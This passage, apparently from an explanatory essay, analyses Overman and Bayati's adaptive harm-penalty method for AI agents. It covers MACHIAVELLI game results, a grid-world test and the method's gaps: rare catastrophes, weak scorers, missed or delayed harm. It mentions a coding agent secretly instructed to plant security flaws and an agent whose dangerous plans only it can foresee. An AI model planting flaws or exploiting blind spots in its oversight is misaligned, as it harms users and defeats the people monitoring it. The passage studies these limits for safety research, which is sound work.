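| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15% target reduced violations by about two fifths without lowering the reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target lowered the reward by about a fifth. Violations slightly exceeded the 5% target in both games, and Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few to reach it in *Hero of Kendrickstone*. The method also kept harm near its target in an experiment with a coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to plant security flaws.

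Another experiment compared an adjustable λ with a fixed one. An agent had to cross a grid without harming animals, which were common in summer and rare in winter. The scorers were attainable utilities like those in Turner and colleagues' method. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent harmed animals on 22.5% of steps and earned a reward of 62. With an adjustable λ, it harmed them on 22.9% of steps and earned 70. In the runs that the paper examines closely, the fixed penalty made the agent wait too long in winter, when moving was fairly safe.

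### One harm in a million steps

A limit on average harm can still allow a single disaster. If an agent acts harmlessly 999,999 times and then releases a virus that kills everyone, its average harm is one millionth per step, far below a 5% target. Because harm can't exceed 1, the virus raises λ by only 0.095, the same as any other harm scored 1, and the increase comes too late to prevent the deaths.

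A long safe period can even make a disaster more likely. In the earlier example, 200 harmless steps lower λ by 1. If λ started at 1.2, where the agent chooses the mild action, it falls to 0.2, where the agent chooses the bold one. A target of zero would stop λ from falling, but harm would still have to occur before λ could rise. The proof would then allow up to 31 full harms in the example, unless designers started λ so high that the agent only ever chose the default. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and should be combined with monitoring of individual actions. That monitoring again needs a judge who can recognise a dangerous action in advance.

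The scorers' abilities matter too. Suppose a harmful action is worth 5 points more to the agent than the default. If the scorers' ratings of the two differ by 10 in total, a λ of 0.5 is enough to stop the agent, and λ rises from zero to that level after six harms. If the ratings differ by only 0.01, λ must reach 500, which takes more than 5,000 harms. If the scorers see no difference at all, no value of λ will stop the agent. This may well happen when only the agent can foresee a plan's danger.

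Someone also has to recognise the harm after it happens. This is easier than predicting it, since people can see that their neighbours are dying without knowing how a virus works. But the MACHIAVELLI experiment didn't test whether a weak judge can recognise harm, because separate runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the agent, identified the violations and so also determined the default action. The experiment shows that weak scorers can restrain a stronger agent when a judge as strong as the agent reports the harm. The labels also take little account of the harm's size, since killing one person and killing a thousand get the same label.

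If the judge misses some of the harm, the method keeps only the observed rate of harm at the target. With a 5% target and a judge who misses 40% of harms at random, the true rate settles at about 8.3%. If the judge misses every harm of one kind, λ can keep falling while that harm continues.

Harm that appears late causes a similar problem. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of up to D steps adds D/n to the limit on average harm after n steps. This hardly matters if the delay is ten steps and the agent takes thousands. But if the farm agent acts once a day and the insects take 15 years to die out, D is about 5,475, and the limit stays above 100% for the whole 15 years.
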